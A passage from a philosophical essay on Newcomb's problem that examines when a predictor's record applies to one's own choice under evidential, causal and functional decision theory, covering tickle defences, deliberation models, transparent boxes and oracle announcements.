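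In his first set of calculations, you know how common the trait is, and you treat the one-boxing rates of people with and without it as unrelated, even within the same group. The predictor's two groups are the same size. If half of all people have the trait, your hit rate is 0.700 whether or not you have it. If 80 percent have it, your hit rate is about 0.735 if you have it and 0.562 if you don't. The following table compares these results with the earlier cases, taking R as 0.7 throughout.

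| What you know | Hit rate for one-boxing | Hit rate for two-boxing | Sum | EDT's choice if the large sum is $1,000,000 | EDT's choice if it is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not your group | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.40 | One box | One box |
| Your group and its p | p | 1 − p | 1.00 | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| You are in the group with a share of 0.8 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 1.43 | One box | One box |
| You are in the group with a share of 0.2 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 1.26 | One box | One box |
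| You are in the private minority of 20 percent | 0.562 | 0.562 | 1.12 | One box | One box |
| You are in the smaller group and have the lopsided opinions | 0.769 | 0.287 | 1.06 | One box | Two boxes |

Private knowledge can therefore remove most of the predictor's advantage over a coin toss in your case without changing what EDT recommends. For someone in the 20 percent minority, one-boxing is still worth more than two-boxing, $562,000 compared with $439,000.

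A rarer trait would lower your hit rate further. If hardly anybody shares it, your choice tells you almost nothing about the group averages the predictor used, and your hit rate falls towards one half. By a rough extension of Neal's calculation, the sum would drop below 1.1 if fewer than about one person in six were like you, and below 1.001 if fewer than about one in 450 were.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people with the trait and people without it choose in unrelated ways. You probably don't believe this about headaches. If you think people with headaches choose much as the rest of their group do, your own choice is evidence about the whole group, and your hit rate stays close to R. The assumption is more reasonable for a trait like having spent years studying decision theory, which could well change how a person chooses.

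In a second set of calculations, Neal lets the rates be related and supposes that you don't know how common the groups or the traits are. His Claim D is that both your hit rates still equal R, despite your private knowledge, if you have no reason to think one group or trait more common than another, or to expect more one-boxing in one than in another. This holds even if you don't think one-boxing is as common as two-boxing. For example, someone who expects most people to take both boxes still gets 0.700, provided she expects this equally of every group and trait.

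Small departures from this symmetry have small effects. If you think one private trait is probably about twice as common as the other, your hit rate is 0.708 if you have the more common one and 0.680 if you don't. If you also think one of the predictor's groups is probably about twice as common as the other, the rates range from 0.669 to 0.719. If you also think two-boxing is more common overall, they range from 0.641 to 0.736. The lowest sum in these cases is about 1.34.

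### Whether real players are ignorant enough

Symmetry requires you to have no opinions that favour one group over another, and you can have such opinions even without data. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, recalls that when he first heard of Newcomb's problem, he thought almost everyone would take both boxes. He concluded that a predictor could be right about 90 percent of the time by forecasting two boxes for everybody. He later learned that he was wrong about how people choose, but while he believed it, his own hit rates would have been 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, and EDT would have advised him to take both boxes.

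Neal uses Stalnaker's mistake as evidence that people have little idea how others choose, and so should be uncertain about the one-boxing rates. That is a fair conclusion about what people ought to believe, but actual players may be more certain. Nozick found that many people thought those on the other side were just being silly, and a player who thinks this may have firm but mistaken views about which groups contain the silly people. The calculations apply to her only after she has given up those views.

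*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) provides some evidence about whether real people apply a predictor's accuracy to themselves. It reports a version of Newcomb's problem with 1,305 participants, in which an AI made the predictions. The first study, with 200 people, compared the AI with a random control. Across the research, over 40 percent of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour, and its predictions multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed reward by 3.39. That would raise a one-boxing rate of 20 percent to about 46 percent. Participants' earnings fell by 10.7 to 42.9 percent.

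So a large minority behaved as if the predictor could predict their individual choices. We can infer less about the others, because taking both boxes doesn't reveal what someone believes about the forecast. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask each participant how likely the forecast was to be right about her, given each choice.

Many people may feel that they are harder to predict than others. The psychologists Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler studied this belief in 2010, and *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* describes three attempts to replicate one of their experiments. In Neal's model, though, if you have a private trait that 80 percent of people share, you are in the majority, where the hit rate is 0.735, slightly better than R. To expect a hit rate below R, you would have to feel exceptional in some way that most people don't.

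Real players do know things of that kind. Neal regards private knowledge as the biggest threat to his condition, and gives the example of someone who feels that her childhood exposure to fringe religious beliefs changed how she thinks. His model has two private traits, while a person has thousands, and she can't learn from the symmetry results which of them matter. He suggests that the predictor could keep its groups secret, so that a player couldn't tell whether she was typical of hers. He adds that it could make the groups so narrow that apparently unusual characteristics were common in them. A former intelligence officer might then be in a group full of former intelligence officers.

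Secrecy seems the more dependable of the two. The predictor doesn't have to guess which facts about herself a player will consider important, and the player is closer to the case in which she doesn't know her group, where the condition holds exactly. Secrecy works less well if she believes she is unusual in a way too rare for any group to capture. She can then reasonably think that the predictor's accuracy with other people is weak evidence of how it will treat her, whatever groups it used.

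Neal doesn't claim that a real predictor would always overcome this. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could set up a valid Newcomb problem this way, and that for his purposes it is enough that one can easily imagine it. That is reasonable for someone who wants a test case for decision theories. For a player with an actual record in front of her, the sum of her own hit rates matters more than whether each is exactly R, and the sum is above 1.001 in all the cases Neal tabulates. The sum can still fall to 1 if she learns how the predictor treats her group, or if she is sure that she has almost nothing in common with the people it studied.

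You may also gain private knowledge after the forecast, such as when you think of a seemingly clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes. Even a predictor that knows only your group can account for such discoveries, because people in its sample had time to think too. Its one-boxing rates already include those who changed their minds because of an argument they thought was their own. Your argument sets you apart only if it would have changed few of their minds.

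## What you learn about yourself while deciding

While you deliberate, you may notice which option attracts you, how much you want the money and how far you trust the predictor. If the forecast depended on these facts, you can infer something about the box's contents before you choose, and your choice may give you no further evidence about them. In that case even EDT favours taking both boxes, however good the predictor's record is. Some defenders of EDT have used this point to argue that EDT and CDT have the same answer to Newcomb's problem.

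### The tickle defence

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines that you feel a tickle in your left little finger if the predictor has put the million in the box, and no tickle otherwise. Once you have checked your finger, you know what is in the box, and taking one box or two tells you nothing more about it. The tickle screens off your act from the forecast. Critics complain that EDT recommends one-boxing only because it would be good news. The tickle defence of EDT is that you already know whether the news is good before you choose.

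A more realistic tickle would be an initial pull towards one option. Suppose 500 of 1,000 players feel drawn to taking one box and 500 to taking both, and nine in ten of each group follow that pull. The table shows how many players would find the million if the predictor detected only the pull, and how many would if it also foresaw most changes of mind.

| Pull and choice | Players | Million found, if the predictor detects only the pull | Million found, if it also foresees changes of mind |
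|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn to one box, took one | 450 | 450 | 405 |
| Drawn to one box, took both | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Drawn to both, took one box | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Drawn to both, took both | 450 | 0 | 45 |

With either method, 450 of the 500 one-boxers and 50 of the 500 two-boxers find the million, so both hit rates are 0.9. But suppose you notice that you feel drawn to taking one box. If the predictor detects only that pull, the million is certainly there, and EDT favours taking both boxes, which it values at $1,001,000, over taking one, which it values at $1,000,000. If the predictor also foresees changes of mind, your chance of the million remains 90 percent if you take one box and 10 percent if you take both, so EDT still favours one box.

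An ordinary record doesn't show which method the predictor uses. Finding out would require asking players about their inclinations before they chose, and breaking down the results by inclination as well as by choice. If, among players inclined to take one box, those who took both found the million as often as those who took only one, the tickle defence would work against this predictor.

Without that breakdown, you have to guess the probability, u, that the predictor also foresees changes of mind. Your chance of finding the million is higher by 0.8u if you take one box, so EDT favours one box when 0.8u exceeds 0.001, or when u is above 1 in 800. If the large sum is only $10,000, u must be above 1 in 8. At the standard payoffs, the tickle defence therefore helps only a player who is almost certain that the predictor used nothing beyond what she can feel.

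The same question arises for Shafir and Tversky's experiment with the supposed MIT program. Neal quotes Ahmed's speculation that the participants thought the program worked by identifying what caused their initial inclinations. If so, Ahmed argues, they knew their inclinations, and taking both boxes was the right choice under EDT. Neal accepts the reasoning but sees little reason to think the participants believed the program worked that way. They had read only that it analysed their pattern of preferences, which could reveal much more than a first inclination.

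### Beliefs and desires as a tickle

Ellery Eells looked for a tickle that every rational player would have. He thought a player would have one if she knew her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call a fact about an agent's beliefs and desires a metatickle when it serves as a tickle.

As Huttegger explains it, Eells's argument assumes that something about the player causes both the forecast and her choice. If she is rational, this common cause can affect her choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one option look best. Once she knows those beliefs and desires, she can learn nothing more from her choice about the common cause or the forecast. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

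Suppose people with a certain brain trait trust predictors and therefore usually take one box. The predictor scans players for the trait and fills the box for anyone who has it. A player who notices how much she trusts the predictor can infer that she has the trait and that her box is full. But this gives her a reason to take both boxes, which people with the trait don't usually do, so her beliefs at the start of deliberation are no longer a reliable guide to her choice.

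Richard Jeffrey's version avoids this difficulty by using the beliefs and desires a player has at the end of deliberation, since those are the ones she acts on. It also doesn't need a common cause. A player who knows her final beliefs and desires, and the rule she uses to choose, knows almost as much about the forecast as she will after acting.

Neal objects that Eells assumes all the players are rational, which gives them probabilities that violate Neal's condition for a genuine Newcomb problem. If Neal is right, Eells has shown that the theories agree about a different problem, in which the people in the record differ from the mixed population Neal has in mind.

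### What introspection can miss

The philosopher David Lewis, who defended CDT, accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. They can still face Newcomb's problem, because something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are.

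Small differences in confidence can change a decision. At the standard payoffs, someone who follows EDT takes one box if she puts the predictor's accuracy at 51 percent and both if she puts it at 50. Few people could tell by introspection which of these estimates they held. A predictor that had watched her bet on other uncertain events might have a better estimate of her confidence than she does.

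A player could also know exactly what she believes and wants but not how she will decide what to do. Two people who both think the predictor is 90 percent accurate and want only money may choose differently because one follows EDT and the other CDT. Someone who wavers between the theories doesn't yet know which she will follow. If the predictor has seen how she resolved such conflicts before, it may have evidence about her choice that she lacks.

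Neal mentions the example of taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You know why you're using this rule, but you probably don't know which choice it gives until you add up the digits. A predictor that expected you to use the rule could have done the sum already. In that case, you get the news about the box when you finish the sum, before you take anything.

Huttegger replies to Lewis that CDT also makes demands that real people may be unable to meet, since an agent has to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He wants to compare the best versions of the two theories, so he assumes agents can meet the demands of each. He also borrows Stalnaker's point that someone can have access to her own beliefs without being able to put them into words. This is a reasonable way to compare the theories, but a player who has a predictor's actual record wants to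 know what to believe about her own box, and her actual limits matter for that.

### How beliefs change during deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey at first said little about how a player gets from her initial beliefs to her final ones. Brian Skyrms tried to explain this by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. Let x be your current probability that you will take both boxes. Let g be your probability of finding the million if you take one box minus your probability of finding it if you take both. As before, EDT favours one box at the standard payoffs whenever g is above 0.001.

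In Skyrms's model, x falls while one-boxing has the higher value and rises while two-boxing does. If g stayed the same, a player who trusted the predictor would almost always end up certain of taking one box. To represent Eells's idea, Skyrms instead lets g shrink towards zero as x approaches 0 or 1, because a player who is nearly certain what she will do has little left to learn from doing it.

Suppose g = 3.2x(1 − x), so that the gap is 0.8 when you are evenly undecided. One-boxing then looks much better, and x falls. When x reaches about 0.0003, g is down to 0.001 and the two options have equal value. If x fell further, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again. So you end up 99.97 percent sure that you will take one box, but, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". You would become certain of taking both boxes only if you started more than 99.97 percent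 sure of it.

If the large sum is $10,000, the options are equal when g is 0.1, and deliberation from an even start stops when you are about 96.8 percent sure of taking one box. In both cases, EDT rates the two options equally at the stopping point, while CDT still rules out one-boxing. On Skyrms's assumptions, therefore, knowing your own beliefs and desires doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree.

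Eells responded by adding an urgency to decide, which makes a player avoid staying undecided late in deliberation. Huttegger objects that this turns EDT into a different theory, because a player's impatience isn't part of the beliefs and preferences that EDT evaluates. He also finds it unclear why urgency alone should lead her to take two boxes instead of one.

Huttegger changes Skyrms's assumption about g instead. In his model, your choice can stop being evidence about the box before you are nearly certain what you will choose. You keep learning about your own inclinations while you are undecided, so g shrinks as you deliberate, whatever x is. Suppose g starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection. For nine rounds you become more inclined to take one box. After the tenth, g is about 0.0008, and you start to turn towards taking both. If the large sum is $10,000, g falls to exactly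 0.1 after three rounds, and any further reflection turns you towards taking both. As g continues to shrink, you become certain that you will take both boxes, whatever your initial inclination.

This also shows why Skyrms's stopping point is fragile. The options are equally good there, but the choice is still evidence about the box. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational player to stop thinking just because the options look equal, since more thought might reveal something relevant. Any reduction in g would then make two-boxing better.

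In the simplest form of the model, the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing always add up to 1. You therefore finish deliberating sure that you will take both boxes, but with even odds that the million is there, which is a strange thing to believe about an accurate predictor. Huttegger explains that this is an artefact of the simplification. If the two probabilities can vary separately, and you become convinced that the box is empty as you grow more certain that you will two-box, you take both boxes expecting only $1,000. You then agree with the proponent of dominance whom Nozick described to Gardner's readers.

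Huttegger defines acting with integrity as making a choice that depends only on your beliefs, your desires and the decision rule you think is correct. EDT and CDT agree for a player who has learned enough about herself and believes she acts with integrity. They can also agree when a hidden influence remains, if g has fallen far enough. If a hidden influence keeps g at 0.01, EDT still favours one box by $9,000 at the standard payoffs, but it favours both boxes by $900 when the large sum is $10,000.

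Huttegger regards the exceptions as special cases, in which a player doubts that she is fully effective as an agent. But a record can make that doubt reasonable. If earlier players examined their motives as carefully as you have, and the predictor still distinguished one-boxers from two-boxers among people who reported the same motives, it was probably using something that introspection doesn't reveal. You could expect g to fall below 0.001 only if you thought you knew yourself much better than they did.

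### The agent's view of her own act

The philosopher Frank Ramsey held that, for the person making it, a present choice is irrelevant to any past event, although it may be a sign of the past to somebody else. If this is right, a spectator can use your choice as evidence about what is in the box, but you can't while you are choosing. Huw Price has defended a similar view in several papers.

One of his arguments is about Coco, who loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. A bodily state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, while the chocolate itself is harmless. In *Egan and Agents*, Coco thinks there is a 90 percent chance that he is in this state if he eats chocolate and a 20 percent chance if he doesn't. A migraine is worth −100 to him and the chocolate 1. If he uses these probabilities, eating has a value of −89 and refraining has a value of −20, so EDT seems to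 imply that he should give up chocolate for no benefit.

Price replies that Coco can't apply the 20 percent figure to himself. Most people who refuse chocolate don't feel like eating it, which is why their refusal is evidence that they aren't in the state. Coco would refuse it to avoid bad news, so he belongs to a different group, for which he has no figures. Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and enjoy the chocolate. *Egan and Agents* points out that this argument doesn't affect the 90 percent figure for eating, and proposes that Coco use the same probability for both options. Eating is then better by 1, whatever that probability is.

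The argument is less persuasive for the boxes. People who ate or refused chocolate before anyone knew about the correlation can't have been trying to avoid the news. But many of the one-boxers in a predictor's record presumably knew how accurate it was and took one box because that would be good news. Their results already count towards r1, so if you take one box for the same reason, the record includes people like you.

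Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues more generally from the authority you have over your own acts. If somebody claims to know that you will take one box, you can make the claim false by taking both. An observer can predict your choice, but you can't treat it as known while you are still deciding. Price describes this view with Wlodek Rabinowicz's phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction". He infers that you can't regard your choice as correlated with anything you could in principle know before making it, because you could use that knowledge to break the correlation. Coco could in principle find out whether he is in the pre-migraine state, so he shouldn't treat eating chocolate as evidence of it.

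The box might be different, because you may have no way of knowing what is in it until you have chosen. Price accepts that a correlation could survive in such a case. His test imagines a random device assigning people to one-boxing or two-boxing, and tells you to ignore any correlation that would then disappear. The correlations for the predictors in the table above would disappear, since neither a person's pull nor her habit of changing her mind affects the device. About half the people in each group would find the million, and the hit rates would total 1.

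So Price expects EDT and CDT to both recommend taking two boxes against any fairly realistic predictor. He recommends taking one box only if the predictor is something like a seer, whose forecasts would be right even about random choices. In that case he is willing to say either that the choice causes the earlier forecast or that CDT gives the wrong advice.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a random choice to yours. Unlike a random device, you have a character that a predictor can study, and it presumably influences your deliberation. Price's appeal to your authority over your act doesn't clearly remove this link. You can't deliberately prove a sealed forecast wrong, because you don't know which choice would do it. An evidential decision theorist can therefore agree that nobody else decides what you will do, and still think your reasoning is the kind that the predictor usually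 predicts correctly.

### Whether it is still a decision

Late in his career, Jeffrey gave up trying to show that EDT handles Newcomb's problem correctly. He argued instead that the problem isn't a decision at all, because the player has so much evidence connecting her act with what is already in the box that she can't see her choice as free or as a cause of what she gets. If he is right, Newcomb's problem is not a counterexample to EDT.

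In 2007 James Joyce, a defender of CDT, replied that Jeffrey had overlooked how a player's beliefs about her own act work. Price quotes his central claim, that such beliefs "provide evidence for their own truth". If you become convinced that you will take both boxes, your conviction is very good evidence that you will, and it can outweigh any earlier evidence that you wouldn't. So while deliberating, you are free to believe what you like about your act and to regard the choice as yours. Joyce concluded that Newcomb's problem is a real decision and a real counterexample to EDT.

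Joyce had already argued in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. Price, following Jenann Ismael, compares these beliefs to saying "I promise", which makes itself true. But his conclusion is the opposite of Joyce's. He thinks that if you have this authority over your act, EDT can ignore the correlations that were supposed to make it give bad advice.

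In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) criticises accounts like Joyce's, on which a decision is a belief that you can justifiably form without being constrained by evidence. She objects that these accounts imply that people have the same freedom over some beliefs they form in response to evidence, and that the accounts rely on a flawed notion of justification.

Even if Joyce is right, his point concerns how likely you are to take each option, which doesn't affect your own-case hit rates. Suppose both hit rates are 0.9. If your probability of taking one box rises from 5 to 95 percent, your overall probability that the million is there rises from 14 to 86 percent. But the hit rates stay at 0.9, so EDT's advice doesn't change.

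Joyce's reply answers Jeffrey's claim that you aren't deciding, but it doesn't show that the predictor's record is irrelevant to you. For the record to be irrelevant, you would need to know something that stops your act from being evidence of what the predictor forecast.

### Choosing by chance

A player in Neal's randomising example has this kind of knowledge. Half the players set a random device to pick one box with probability 0.8, the other half set that probability to 0.2, and the predictor forecasts each player's likelier choice. If you didn't know your own setting, EDT would value one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Once you have settled on 0.8, you know that the million is in the box, so your choice is no further evidence about its contents, and EDT favours taking both boxes, as CDT does. The same holds if you have settled on 0.2 and know that the box is empty.

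Choosing the setting, by contrast, does give you evidence about what is in the box. Under EDT, the higher setting is better, because settling on 0.8 has an expected value of 0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000, or $1,000,200, while settling on 0.2 has an expected value of only $800. Once you have chosen 0.8, however, ignoring the device and taking both boxes has a higher expected value under EDT than obeying it. But if you were always going to do that, you never really settled on 0.8, and the predictor's success in sorting people who obey their devices doesn't guarantee that it put the million in your box.

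Neal notes that players in the standard problem rarely have a reason to choose at random. He also mentions a variant from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the predictor fills the box with probability p if it foresees that you will take one box with probability p. Your expected payoff is then p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. EDT recommends setting p to 1, because a higher p is stronger evidence that the box is full, while CDT recommends setting it to 0, because the box's contents are already fixed. If you choose p = 0.5, the predictor's forecast matches your act only half the time, even though it has foreseen your odds exactly.

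## When the predictor tells you its prediction

In the standard problem, players choose without knowing the forecast. Neal makes this one of his conditions. The people in a predictor's record therefore couldn't react to their forecasts. If the predictor tells you yours, you can react, and the record doesn't show how accurately the predictor forecasts people who can.

Suppose a predictor has been right about 990 of 1,000 players, none of whom saw its forecast before choosing. It then plays with 1,000 similar people and reads each of them the forecast before they choose. If 100 of them deliberately defy the forecast, the predictor will be wrong about all 100. If the other 900 ignore what they hear, it will still be right about 99 percent of them, or 891. Its overall accuracy drops from 99 percent to 89.1 percent.

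A more careful predictor would allow for the effect of its announcement by working out what you would do if it announced one box and what you would do if it announced two. A record of sealed forecasts doesn't test whether it can do either. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes a similar point about AI systems trained to forecast. If no forecast in the training data affected the outcome, the system could learn to predict what will actually happen, or what would happen if it made no prediction. You can't tell from the training data which it has learned.

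### Four ways to respond to a transparent box

The predictor can also reveal its prediction by making both boxes transparent, so you can see whether the million is there. You then have four possible policies, since you can take one box or both when the million is there, and one or both when it isn't. The table includes each policy's average winnings, assuming the predictor puts the million in if it expects you to take only that box when you see it full, and is right about that 99 percent of the time.

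| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Forecasts that would come true | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One box | One box | One box only | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes only | $11,000 |
| Conform | One box | Two boxes | Either | $990,010 |
| Defy | Two boxes | One box | Neither | $10,010 |

A player who defies the forecast takes both boxes if he sees a full box and only one if he sees an empty box, so nobody can correctly predict his final choice. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that, because of such players, no predictor can fill the box for exactly those people who end up taking one box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) therefore use the rule in the table, which depends only on what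 the player would do with a full box. The predictor can apply this rule even to a defiant player, leaving his box empty because he would take both if it were full. He then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

A player who conforms makes either forecast come true, so a predictor needs no skill to be right about her. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of 1,000 players to decide whether to fill the box, and 600 of them conform, 200 always take one box and 200 always take both. The forecasts will be right for all 600 conformists and about half of the others. Both hit rates are then 0.8, for a total of 1.6. If the forecasts were sealed, the total would be 1. When players can see the forecast, high hit rates may only mean that many of them conform.

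### What a record with transparent boxes tests

In Arbital's version, Omega has been right in a couple of dozen games, so everyone who saw a full box took only that box. Some players who saw an empty box indignantly insisted that they would have taken only that box if it had been full. Arbital replies that they are probably wrong about themselves, given Omega's accuracy in the cases that can be checked.

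This inference is weak without more information. A predictor that filled the box only for the most obvious one-boxers would be right in every case anyone could check, while leaving many other one-boxers with an empty box. An experimenter could test for this by recording the predictions and then showing a full box to randomly chosen players whom the predictor expected to take both boxes. If nearly all of them took both, the indignant players would probably be wrong.

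Under EDT and CDT, the record no longer matters to the choice of a player who can see into a transparent box. She knows what the box holds before she chooses, as does a player who has worked out the forecast from her group, so both theories recommend taking two boxes. FDT still recommends taking one. Arbital assumes that Omega can make mistakes, because otherwise a player who sees a full box would have to consider an impossible event when she thinks about taking both.

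In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned as EDT does. Instead, they argued that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the predictor will put in the million. After some discussion, many agreed that this argument also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. Some people who take one box in the standard problem may therefore care more about being the kind of person the predictor rewards than about what their choice is evidence of.

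If Omega's record shows that it is nearly always right, a full box is still strong evidence that you will take only that box. Arbital describes a way to profit from this, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. You decide to take one box if the stock market rises by the end of the day and both if it falls. If the box is full, you buy options that pay off when the market rises. This works only if Omega can predict the market, and a record of ordinary players shows only that Omega can predict people.

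### Gallow's oracle

An announcement could also come from someone who has seen the future. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, imagines an oracle who learns about future events because those events cause her beliefs, much as past events cause our memories. She could be a time traveller or have a crystal ball. Gallow assumes that her announcements are generally accurate, without giving a percentage, but allows that she could be wrong about you. He argues that such cases create no difficulty for CDT that it didn't already have, although several philosophers have thought that they create a special one.

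One of Gallow's cases, the Pauper's Problem, appeared in earlier work by David Lewis and others. You are a pauper, and a prince will send you into battle tomorrow. You can spend your life savings on armour, which would raise your chance of survival from 10 to 90 percent. Before you decide, the oracle tells you that you will survive. You value your life ten times as much as your savings, so he scores surviving with your savings as 11, surviving without them as 10, dying with them as 1 and losing both as 0.

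Gallow argues that knowing you will survive doesn't make armour a waste of money, because you don't know that you will survive whatever you do. If you are going to buy the armour, it will probably be what saves you, and you would probably die without it. If you aren't going to buy it, you will survive without it.

Let c be your probability that you will buy the armour. If you do buy it, buying is worth 10, and going without would have been worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1, or 2. If you don't buy it, going without is worth 11, and buying would have been worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. CDT therefore gives these values:

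Value of buying = 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c

Value of not buying = 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

Buying has the higher value when c is above 0.2. So CDT tells you to buy the armour if you think there is more than a one in five chance that you will, and not to buy it if you think the chance is smaller. Gallow considers this kind of dependence an old fault in CDT. It also arises in cases where nobody has seen the future. For example, if your fairy godmother predicted which of two cities you would visit and left a cake there, CDT tells you to go to whichever city you think you will visit.

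This is a fair defence of the claim that the problem isn't new, though it won't help a pauper who wants to know what to do. EDT gives him a definite answer if he is certain that the oracle is right, because surviving with his savings is better than surviving without them. If he isn't certain, her accuracy matters a great deal. Suppose she is right with probability a, whether or not the person will survive and whether or not he buys armour. If she tells him he will survive and he goes without armour, his chance of surviving is:

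0.1a ÷ (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

If the predictor is 95 percent accurate and tells a soldier he will survive, his chance of surviving without armour is only 68 percent, so EDT recommends buying it. EDT recommends going without only if her accuracy is above about 98.8 percent. The soldier should also ask for her record with people who had no armour, because if half the soldiers buy it, about 90 percent of her correct predictions of survival will be for soldiers wearing it.

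### Holding the announcement fixed

The philosopher Reuben Stern defends the kind of reasoning that Gallow rejects. In his example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells you that a future medical test will find that yours have blackened. Stern thinks you should smoke, because you know that your lungs will blacken whatever you do. In his theory, you hold the announced fact fixed when you consider each option.

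Gallow also assumes that almost nothing except smoking blackens the lungs. If you then don't smoke, you have evidence that the oracle was wrong or that you misremember what she told you. If you do smoke, your lungs will blacken as she predicted, but you could have prevented it.

Gallow makes the same point with a simpler choice, between $1 and $100, where the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. He thinks you should take the $100, even though the oracle would then be wrong. He compares you to someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting. That knowledge doesn't make it reasonable for him to stay in bed, because he would lose it if he got up. Suppose the oracle instead tells you that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. On Stern's theory, you hold this fixed even when you consider taking the $1, so the two options look equally good because you end up $100 richer either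 way. This seems a serious objection to the theory.

Christopher Hitchcock disagrees with CDT about another of Gallow's cases. Santa has left a toy for either you or your sister and a lump of coal for the other. The oracle tells you that the toy is in whichever gift you will put a sticker on. Under CDT, both choices are equally good, since the sticker can't move the toy. Under Hitchcock's theory, you first suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift and then take account of what the oracle told you. The toy is then certainly yours, so you should put the sticker on your own gift.

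Gallow asks what you would think if your sister were choosing and you could see inside the gifts. If she paid $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, she would be wasting her money, whichever gift held the toy. This repeats the dominance argument, which is no more likely to persuade an evidential decision theorist here than it was with the opaque box.

### What an announced prediction covers

The same issue came up for ordinary bets in an online discussion. In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the Yankees win 90 percent of their games against the Red Sox. If you bet on the Yankees, you gain 1 when they win and lose 2 when they don't. If you bet on the Red Sox, you gain 2 when they win and lose 1 when they don't. On average, you therefore gain 0.7 by betting on the Yankees and lose 0.7 by betting on the Red Sox.

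Before you bet, an oracle tells you whether you will win. If you are going to win, you would rather win 2 than 1, and if you are going to lose, you would rather lose 1 than 2. Either way, it seems you should bet on the Red Sox, but someone who always does this will lose nine times out of ten.

Chris Leong, in *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*, argues that the mistake is to apply the announcement to bets you don't make. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and you would bet on them if the oracle told you that you would win. The oracle can then truthfully tell you so. If you had been going to bet on the Red Sox instead, you would have lost, and the oracle wouldn't have told you that you would win.

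Leong also describes a bettor who would prove the oracle wrong whichever outcome it announced. The Yankees are going to win, but he would bet on the Red Sox if told he would win his bet and on the Yankees if told he would lose. He behaves like the defiant player from the transparent boxes, and the oracle can avoid a mistake only by staying silent.

Vladimir Nesov suggested a different principle, that a prediction only has to be true in the world where the oracle delivers it, which may not be the actual world. He imagined an oracle that charges a large fee after each prediction. Your best strategy would be to plan to make any prediction false, so that the oracle never delivers one and you never pay. Leong added Nesov's principle to his post as a more general version of his own. Nesov replied that his principle was a somewhat different point and left out a necessary part of Leong's, which is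 that even in the world where the oracle delivers a prediction, it has to be true only of the decision you would actually make there.

So they agree that the oracle's accuracy guarantees nothing about acts you don't perform. But while you deliberate, you don't yet know which act you will perform, so Nesov proposes that you assume the prediction is correct for every option you consider. He thinks this is no stranger than imagining yourself making different decisions, which you already do even though your reasoning will lead to only one of them. Leong said he wouldn't necessarily be strongly against this, but he was unsure what an oracle's prediction has to cover.

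Leong's account seems better for the bet. If you assume that "you will win" holds for both bets, you are back to the reasoning that favors the Red Sox and loses money. The assumption would be right in another commenter's example, where someone promises to fix the game so that you win whichever bet you make. So whether an announcement would also hold for your other options depends on how it comes to be true. You can't learn this from a record of correct announcements, because the record covers only the bets people made.

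Leong also thinks his argument undermines two-boxing in the standard problem, because it shows that the prediction can vary with what you would do. He admits that he has shown this only for predictions the oracle shares. Even for those predictions, a causal decision theorist can accept that the oracle's announcement depended on how you were disposed to respond and still deny that your present choice can change it.

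One commenter objected that if the oracle tells you that you will win and you then bet on the Red Sox and lose, it was never an oracle. A real one would sometimes have to stay silent. If so, it can have a perfect record even in a population full of people who would defy it, as long as it never tells them its predictions. You would need to know how often it stayed silent, and with whom, to judge from its record how predictable people are in general. If it does tell you its prediction, that is some evidence that you won't defy it.

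## How the rival decision theories use the record

Suppose the forecast is sealed again and you have decided that the record applies to you. You think the predictor is right about you with probability 0.8, whichever option you take. Supporters of EDT, CDT and FDT could all accept that figure. They disagree about which probability of a full box you should use to calculate each option's value.

EDT uses the 0.8 directly. The opaque box is 80 percent likely to be full if you take it alone and 20 percent likely if you take both, so one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. You would also bet at these odds after choosing. You would want at least $800,000 to sell the unopened opaque box if you had taken it alone, but only $200,000 if you had taken both. A causal decision theorist would set the same prices, so an evidential decision theorist can ask why the causal theorist uses a different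 probability a minute earlier, when deciding what to take.

David Lewis explained why in 1981. He divided the possibilities into what he called dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how the things you care about depend on what you do. In Newcomb's problem there are two, one for a full box and one for an empty box. The theories weight them differently:

EDT: value of act A = Σ C(K | A) × payoff of A if K is true

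CDT: value of act A = Σ C(K) × payoff of A if K is true

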